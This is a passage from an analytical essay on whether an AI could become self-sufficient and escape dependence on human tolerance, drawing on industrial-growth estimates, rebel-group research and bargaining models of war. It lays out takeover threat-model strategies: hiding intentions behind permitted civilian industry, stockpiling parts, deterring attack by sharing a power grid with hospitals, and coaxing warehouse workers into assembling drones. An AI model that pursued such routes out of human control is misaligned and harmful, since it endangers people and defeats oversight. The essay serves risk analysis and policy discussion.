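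Energy also limits how fast the economy could grow later. A solar power industry can't double much faster than its panels generate the energy used to make them. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts this time at about 1.6 years with present technology, counting the whole supply chain, which is longer than in any other sector. Oil and gas would allow faster growth, but Binder estimates that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. He thinks that after decades of engineering advances, lightweight panels designed to last only a year could generate the energy used to make them in days.

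An AI that only wanted to be independent would probably never reach these limits. Binder assumes that a robot uses about one kilowatt, so a hundred million robots would need about 100 gigawatts, or around 3% of the electricity the world produces now. The factories and mines where they worked would need much more.

Poorer ores may not slow growth much. Binder estimates that copper and nickel mines would need two or three times as much equipment per ton after several doublings, but mining is only about 1% of output (Binder 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*).

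Time may be a bigger obstacle than cost. The International Energy Agency found that major mines that opened in the 2010s took more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production, with much of that time spent on exploration, studies and permits. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note argued that growth could still be fast even if mines are slow to build. If a mine takes three years to build and robots double every year, the robots can start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. This works once the first mines are open, but until then the robots have only the metal that existing mines and scrap can supply.

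*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold and examines nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks. Binder's faster estimates assume that AI eliminates all the time spent on permits. In his simpler model, output would still double in about a year and a half even if every new building tied up its materials for two years before it became useful. Forethought says in its summary of the interview that roughly annual doubling holds up even under heavy regulation. That may be true of rules that delay construction, but not if a government refuses to allow it. Binder replies that the work would then move to a more permissive state or country.

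Chips are the most serious gap for an AI, because extra steel can't replace them. A reader told Binder that doubling the production of advanced chips every year looked like the main obstacle to doubling everything else. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that chipmakers could allow for long delays by building more plants at once. He also said he hadn't investigated this in detail and might have missed a bottleneck within a larger sector.

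Any model in dollars has the weakness of assuming that one can always buy more machinery, even when there is only one seller, as with ASML's lithography machines.

### The parts a factory can't make

A robot factory that makes nearly all its own parts may still depend completely on whoever makes the rest. *Closure* is the share of its own parts and materials that a production system can make for itself. If closure is *c*, producing an output *Y* takes (1 − *c*) × *Y* in parts from outside. If outsiders supply a fixed amount *S* each year, then

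*Y* ≤ *S*/(1 − *c*)

Suppose outsiders supply parts worth as much as 10,000 complete robots a year. At 90% closure, the factory can make at most 100,000 robots a year. At 99% it can make a million, and at 99.9% ten million. Output can't grow past these limits, however short the doubling time, unless the outsiders send more parts or the factory starts making another part itself.

The idea comes from space engineering. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), based on a summer 1980 study at the University of Santa Clara, describes a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon that would use local materials to expand and eventually build copies of itself. The study group asked whether such a factory could supply all its own materials, parts and methods of assembly. To prove that it could make its own parts, they would have had to list every part, down to the screws, washers and springs,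 and show that the factory could make each one. Instead, they argued more loosely that this was plausible.

Robert Freitas, one of the study's editors, argued in a 1981 paper that existing automation technology made it feasible to design such a factory. In *Self-replicating systems* (1980), Vontiesenhausen, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, proposed a 20-year development and demonstration program. More than 45 years later, nobody has built a self-copying factory, though nobody seems to have paid for a serious attempt either. The NASA design was remotely controlled, according to the abstract of *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), so people on Earth would have remained in charge even if the factory had made every part.

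On Earth, the economy as a whole already makes all its own parts, but it still needs people for work that machines can't yet do. Binder applies the same arithmetic to that work. If people still had to do one task in 20, he writes, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. He expects someone to have automated the last tasks by then.

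This is a good answer to the claim that a few hard-to-automate jobs would prevent rapid growth. But, like the factory in Lee's example, an economy that had grown twentyfold in this way would still stop if its human workers stopped working.

If people died or refused to help, *S* would fall to zero and an AI would have to rely on what it had stored. High closure would make those stores last much longer. Suppose the AI replaces a million robots a year at 99% closure, and so needs outside parts worth 10,000 robots each year. A stockpile worth 100,000 robots would last ten years, and chips and bearings don't take up much space. But if the AI doubled its production every year, it would use up the same stockpile in the fourth year. An AI that couldn't yet make some essential part would do better to grow slowly until it had learned how.

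## Whether an AI with its own supplies would still depend on people's tolerance

An AI whose robots could make every part they needed would no longer depend on human labor. It would have no constituency and no use for one, so the comparison with guerrillas might seem to break down entirely. The argument for that conclusion has four steps:

1. Guerrillas avoid harming villagers because they live off them.
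2. An AI with its own robots, factories and power plants would not live off anyone.
3. So it would not have this reason to avoid harming people.
4. Governments also couldn't defeat it by cutting it off from the people who feed and hide it.

Cutting rebels off from the people has been a common strategy. In the 1950s, the British moved about half a million rural people in Malaya into guarded villages so that they couldn't supply the Communist guerrillas. This strategy wouldn't cut off a self-sufficient AI's supplies, because the AI wouldn't get them from people.

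The first and last steps of the argument are the weakest. Guerrillas may have other reasons for restraint, and a government that can't starve an enemy may still be able to bomb it.

### Rebels who did not need villagers

Some rebels get their money from drugs, diamonds or a foreign government. In *Inside Rebellion* (2007), the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein asked whether such groups treat civilians differently from groups that live off the local population. He compared four groups in three countries, interviewed nearly 200 fighters and civilians, and collected figures on the violence. All three states were weak enough for a rebellion to take hold in the countryside but strong enough to threaten it, so state strength can't explain much of the difference between the groups.

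| Group | What it was built on | Violence against civilians |
|---|---|---|
| National Resistance Army, Uganda, 1981–86 | Ethnic ties | Selective and comparatively rare |
| Shining Path, national organization, Peru, 1980–92 | Ideology | Selective and systematic |
| Shining Path, Upper Huallaga Valley committee, Peru | The drug trade | Selective at first, later indiscriminate and increasingly brutal |
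| Renamo, Mozambique, 1976–92 | A foreign sponsor | Indiscriminate and brutal |

Weinstein found that rebel groups that started out with natural resources or a foreign sponsor tended to commit a lot of indiscriminate violence, while those that started out poor committed far fewer abuses and chose their targets.

Even the more restrained rebel groups could be frightening. A Ugandan whom Weinstein calls Samuel first met the National Resistance Army at two in the morning, while he and his father were rounding up escaped cattle. One of the rebels, a local leader, asked for their support and warned that if they reported the group, it would come back and kill the whole family. Samuel and his father began supplying food. Samuel later joined a village council that the rebels had organized. The council warned the rebels of army movements and could report rebels who misbehaved.

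Weinstein attributes the bad behavior of rebels with money mostly to the recruits they attract, rather than to their being able to do without the villagers' goodwill. A group that can pay attracts people who want quick rewards and will leave if its leaders don't let them loot. A poor group can offer only promises, so it attracts people who believe in the cause and will accept discipline. Abuse also makes civilians resist, and the rebels then take revenge.

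Four groups are too few to establish a general rule. Weinstein also compared civil wars around the world, but he had to use total combat deaths, which include people killed by governments. Wood (2014), in *Opportunities to kill or incentives for restraint?*, tested a related idea on rebel groups since the Cold War. Stronger groups tended to be less violent toward civilians if they could draw on local support, but more violent if they had other resources. This result is more worrying for the AI case, because it suggests that strength is most dangerous in a group that doesn't need the people around it.

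### What carries over to an AI

Weinstein's explanation doesn't fit an AI very well. An AI wouldn't have to pay its copies, and it would probably control its robots much better than Renamo's leaders controlled their fighters. Some of Renamo's victims suffered because of that lack of control, but an AI would harm people mainly if it wanted to or didn't care whether they were hurt. Having its own supplies would remove one of the AI's reasons for restraint, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to attack.

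Weinstein also found that a group's early habits tend to last. An AI would start out needing people and become independent later, so its early restraint might last too. But the closest of his cases is probably the Upper Huallaga committee, a branch of a disciplined movement in a region with a lot of drug money, and its restraint did not last. Independence might change little if training had made the AI care about people, but if it had behaved well only because it calculated that it needed them, it would have no further reason to do so.

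Rebel groups are only a partial test of whether an AI would depend on people's tolerance, because they need people to join them. Renamo demanded food from villagers every week and abducted boys. Its foreign sponsors, first Rhodesia and then South Africa, made it less dependent on villagers' goodwill, but they could also stop helping. An AI whose developer pays the electricity bill is in a similar position, because the developer could stop paying.

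Rebels with plenty of money still need information. According to Weinstein, groups without local ties have trouble finding out who is betraying them, so they punish the wrong people and provoke more resistance. An AI could have the same trouble, because people planning to attack it could meet in person and leave their phones at home.

Restraint can also win support abroad. *Rebel Groups, International Humanitarian Law, and Civil War Outcomes* (2020) argues that since the Cold War, rebels who spare civilians have used their restraint to seek diplomatic support from Western governments. This works best when the government they are fighting abuses civilians. An AI might behave well for a similar reason, at least while other governments could help or hurt it.

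Outside resources also don't make a group unbeatable. Of Weinstein's four groups, only the National Resistance Army took power, and it was one of the two that started out poor. Moving the villagers didn't always work either. Mozambique's government gathered farmers into communal villages, where soldiers and militias watched them at night. In 1982 Renamo burned four of these villages near Maringuè, and at least one family moved back to its land and lived under the rebels.

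### Cooperation without support

Guerrillas may need less goodwill than Mao thought. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), Stathis Kalyvas separates what civilians think from what they do. In one Vietnamese village, a farmer might attend a Communist rally at midnight, then send his children to the new government school in the morning and vote in a local election. The local Communists reported that 90% of the villagers actively backed the revolution, while the village chief reported that more than 95% had voted, nearly all for anti-Communists.

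Kalyvas argues that people with no alternative often cooperate with whoever controls the place where they live, even if they are unhappy about it. He thinks military strength usually does more than people's earlier politics to determine who gains control. But usually neither side has enough troops to control the whole country, so both rely on informers and selective violence in contested areas.

A farmer who attends a rebel group's midnight rally may not support the rebels. If an AI controlled a town's power, wages and security, it could probably get similar cooperation from people who hated it, and it could hire or coerce the workers it still needed. So having no supporters wouldn't make an AI completely unlike human rebels, since some of them also rely on obedience.

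Rebels need people not to give them away. Kalyvas calls the difficulty of telling fighters from civilians the *identification problem*. According to a CIA estimate he cites, American and allied forces carried out nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam from 1966 to 1968, and fewer than 1% made contact with the enemy. In 1965 Peru spent more than $10 million to defeat about 100 poorly armed guerrillas. But guerrillas are vulnerable once someone identifies them. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people to betrayal from within than to German action.

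Robots could replace the villagers who bring food and carry the wounded, but they couldn't make a power plant look like a farmer.

### Why an industrial AI would resemble a state

Mines, chip plants and data centers are hard to hide, because satellites can photograph them and people nearby know where they are. AI software is easier to hide, because a copy could run on one rented server among millions. But an AI that runs on people's servers still depends on human industry. To be self-sufficient, it would need its own industry, and having such visible sites would make it more like a small state than a guerrilla band. States can survive without their neighbors' goodwill if they can defend themselves or deter attacks.

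An AI might need a lot of industry to survive an attack. Suppose it needed 20 kinds of plant, with *n* plants of each kind, and each plant independently had a 20% chance of surviving. The AI could carry on if at least one plant of every kind survived:

chance of carrying on = (1 − 0.8^*n*)^20

| Plants of each kind | Chance of carrying on |
|---|---|
| 1 | Practically zero |
| 5 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 10% |
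| 20 | 79% |
| 30 | 98% |

These numbers are invented, and a sensible attacker wouldn't choose targets at random. If only one plant could make lithography machines, the attacker would aim at that plant. The AI could improve its chances with stockpiles and buried sites. But an AI that could survive after a plague killed everyone, as in Cotra's test, might still not survive a war with people who wanted to destroy it.

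An AI could also deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, or by sharing a grid with hospitals and cities so that cutting off its power would hurt people too. Neither requires anyone's support, but both fit the definition of political dependence because the AI would still need people not to attack, even though it would be relying on their fear.

### Permits, neighbors and ordinary factories

Before an AI has its own industry, people have much more power over it, because someone has to finance, approve and build the plants. In the comments on his 2023 essay in Understanding AI, Lee imagined an AI that wanted to build an army and had a trillion dollars and the mental labor of a million workers. In most rich countries, it would need a permit for any large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and find out what the factory was for. Workers would realize what they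 were making, and some would tell the government.

Lee also considers a remote Pacific island, but the AI would have to build ports and airports there before it could build the factories, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make many small arms, but he thinks a global war would also require heavy equipment. He acknowledges that a superintelligent AI might think of something he hasn't.

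This objection is strong against a secret robot army but weaker against civilian industry. Companies already get permits for enormous data centers and robot factories, and they intend to use these facilities for the permitted purposes. An AI could let them build everything in the open and hide only what it intended to do later.

Another reader pointed out that an AI might not need new factories to cause trouble. Amazon warehouse workers pick and pack goods as a machine directs, so they might not notice if a hostile AI were choosing the deliveries. The AI could send out toy drones and use fake phone calls to persuade the recipients to assemble them. Lee had trouble seeing how an AI could take over the world this way.

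People's consent therefore matters most during the build-up, but they may not realize what they are consenting to. When a town council approves one data center or a factory owner buys ten robots to save on wages, nobody asks them whether AI should be able to operate without human support.

### Firms and governments that stop needing people

Competition could make it hard even for people who understand the risk to refuse automation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI seizing power. It claims that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to function.

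For more than a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to labor. A government that taxes workers has good reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think that if a government's income came mainly from taxes on AI profits, it would have little incentive to make sure its citizens were represented. Weinstein found a similar pattern among rebels who could raise money without civilians' consent, though he mainly described a problem of recruitment.

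Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why companies would replace people anyway:

- AI systems can work without rest, and a company can copy a good one instead of training another employee.
- Employers have to follow wage and safety laws for people, but few comparable rules apply to AI.
- People stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which leaves employers with fewer human workers to choose from.
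- A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't.

The companies that gain from automation can then spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but have less and less say over what the economy does. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't meet their basic needs. Governments have abused their people before, but those that failed to provide for them eventually collapsed because they still needed them, and a fully automated state would not need its people.

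The argument identifies real incentives but doesn't show how strong they are. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one while earning a great deal from the oil, which suggests that institutions can outlast some of the need that produced them. But Norway still depends on Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army, so it isn't a test of a government that needs nobody.

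If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose much of their ability to stop an AI before it became self-sufficient, even if no hostile AI planned it. They also say that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this loss, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

### When a deal would be better than war

An AI that needed people's tolerance might be able to bargain for it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein points out that most conflicts don't end in war, because war destroys things both sides want. He considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power, have goals that conflict with ours, and can reason about what we will do.

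Goldstein uses the *bargaining model of war*, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. In a simple version, two sides divide something worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability *p*, and whoever won, the AI would lose *a* from the fighting and people would lose *h*. The AI does better in peace if it gets more than *p* − *a*, and people do better if they give up less than *p* + *h*. If the AI has a 40% chance of winning and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting, both prefer peace if the deal gives the AI between 30% and 50%.

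The AI and people may fail to reach a deal if they disagree about who would win a war. Suppose the AI puts its chances at 70% and people put them at 30%. The AI would demand at least 60% of what is at stake, and people would offer at most 40%. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war, and AIs and people may analyze the same information differently.

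A deal may also fail because the AI is getting stronger. Suppose its chance of winning a fight is 20% now but will be 80% in a few years. If people fight now, they can expect 0.7, which is their 0.8 chance of winning minus the 0.1 they would lose by fighting. If they wait, they may have to accept as little as 0.1, because the AI can demand a new deal once it is stronger, and people would find it hard to believe a promise not to.

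Goldstein also worries that the two sides would have trouble limiting a war once it started. Countries can agree to spare each other's civilians and cities, or to keep the fighting within certain borders. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, so people would have nothing comparable to spare in return.

If robots and factories replaced the human workers an AI needed, it would lose less by fighting, so *a* would fall and leave less room for a deal. People would have a reason to attack before the AI became self-sufficient, and the AI would have a reason to hide how close it was. But its factories and mines would give it territory, which the two sides could agree not to attack.

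Goldstein suggests better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast they grow, and a role for AI systems in democratic institutions. He also suggests granting AI systems territory, to make them more like human states. Territory might help limit a war, but it could also give an AI the industrial base it needs to stop depending on people.

The model stops being useful when one side is vastly stronger. As Goldstein says, it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills. An AI would have reason to bargain only while people could still do it serious harm.

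He also considers a civil war in which poorly coordinated AI systems fight as guerrillas inside existing countries, most likely in weak states. With no industry of their own, these systems would need other people's servers and electricity, so the old strategy of cutting guerrillas off from their supplies would apply again.

### Keeping people necessary on purpose

If needing people makes an AI less dangerous, governments could try to preserve that need. Some of Lee's readers suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity or requiring a human operator on site. The reader who proposed operators thought one person could control up to ten robots, and that this would still be affordable. A million robots would then need 100,000 operators on duty, or at least 400,000 in all if the robots ran around the clock. An AI would have trouble secretly hiring or coercing that many people.

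But an operator who approves whatever the software suggests isn't much of a safeguard. The rule would work better if operators could cut the power with a switch that isn't connected to any network, and if they understood the work well enough to know when to use it.

The reader who wanted to ban dexterous robots would have allowed big, clumsy ones, and thought robots would generally be easier to regulate than software. Another reader objected that aligning AI with human goals would be cheaper and would keep the benefits of automation. That is probably true if alignment works, but the second reader conceded that it might not.

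Rivalry between countries is a bigger obstacle to banning dexterous robots than cost. *China's humanoid robots have been taking over the global market* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chinese companies supplied 90% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025. If the United States alone banned dexterous robots, most of the industry would carry on. A ban would have to include China to do much good, and each country would worry that the other was cheating.

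### The American ban on foreign robots

The United States has restricted new foreign-made humanoid robots, but for other reasons. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. An FCC fact sheet (2026) defines these as mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged machines. Most electronic devices need the agency's authorization before anyone can import or sell them, and new models of listed equipment can't get it. The order also covers foreign-made power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid.

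CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026) describes the ban as a move against China, but the order applies to robots made in any foreign country, though the Department of War can exempt those it considers safe. The Standard's *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI buildout* reports that the FCC will probably exempt many suppliers outside China. Already authorized models can stay on sale, and the order doesn't affect sales to the federal government.

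The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) gives two official grounds. The first is that relying on foreign robots makes American supply chains vulnerable. The second is cybersecurity, because someone could use the robots to spy on Americans or take control of them remotely. Neither concerns keeping human workers necessary.

The concern about remote control does apply to a hostile AI, which might be able to take over robots it didn't build. But making the robots in America wouldn't prevent that if they still ran on networked software.

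The ban shows that a government can restrict robots quickly when it sees a rival as a threat. The security agencies sent their findings to the FCC on July 27, and the order took effect the next day. The ban may not slow robotics much, though. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Liu that he expected it to have minimal effect on Chinese companies, partly because many of them were looking to Europe.

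The Trump administration also wants companies to move production to the United States. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *With Chinese humanoid robots banned from U.S*, Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to be able to make 30,000 robots a year there by 2028. The ban will probably help Hyundai and Tesla sell more robots, which would give them another reason to expand their factories.
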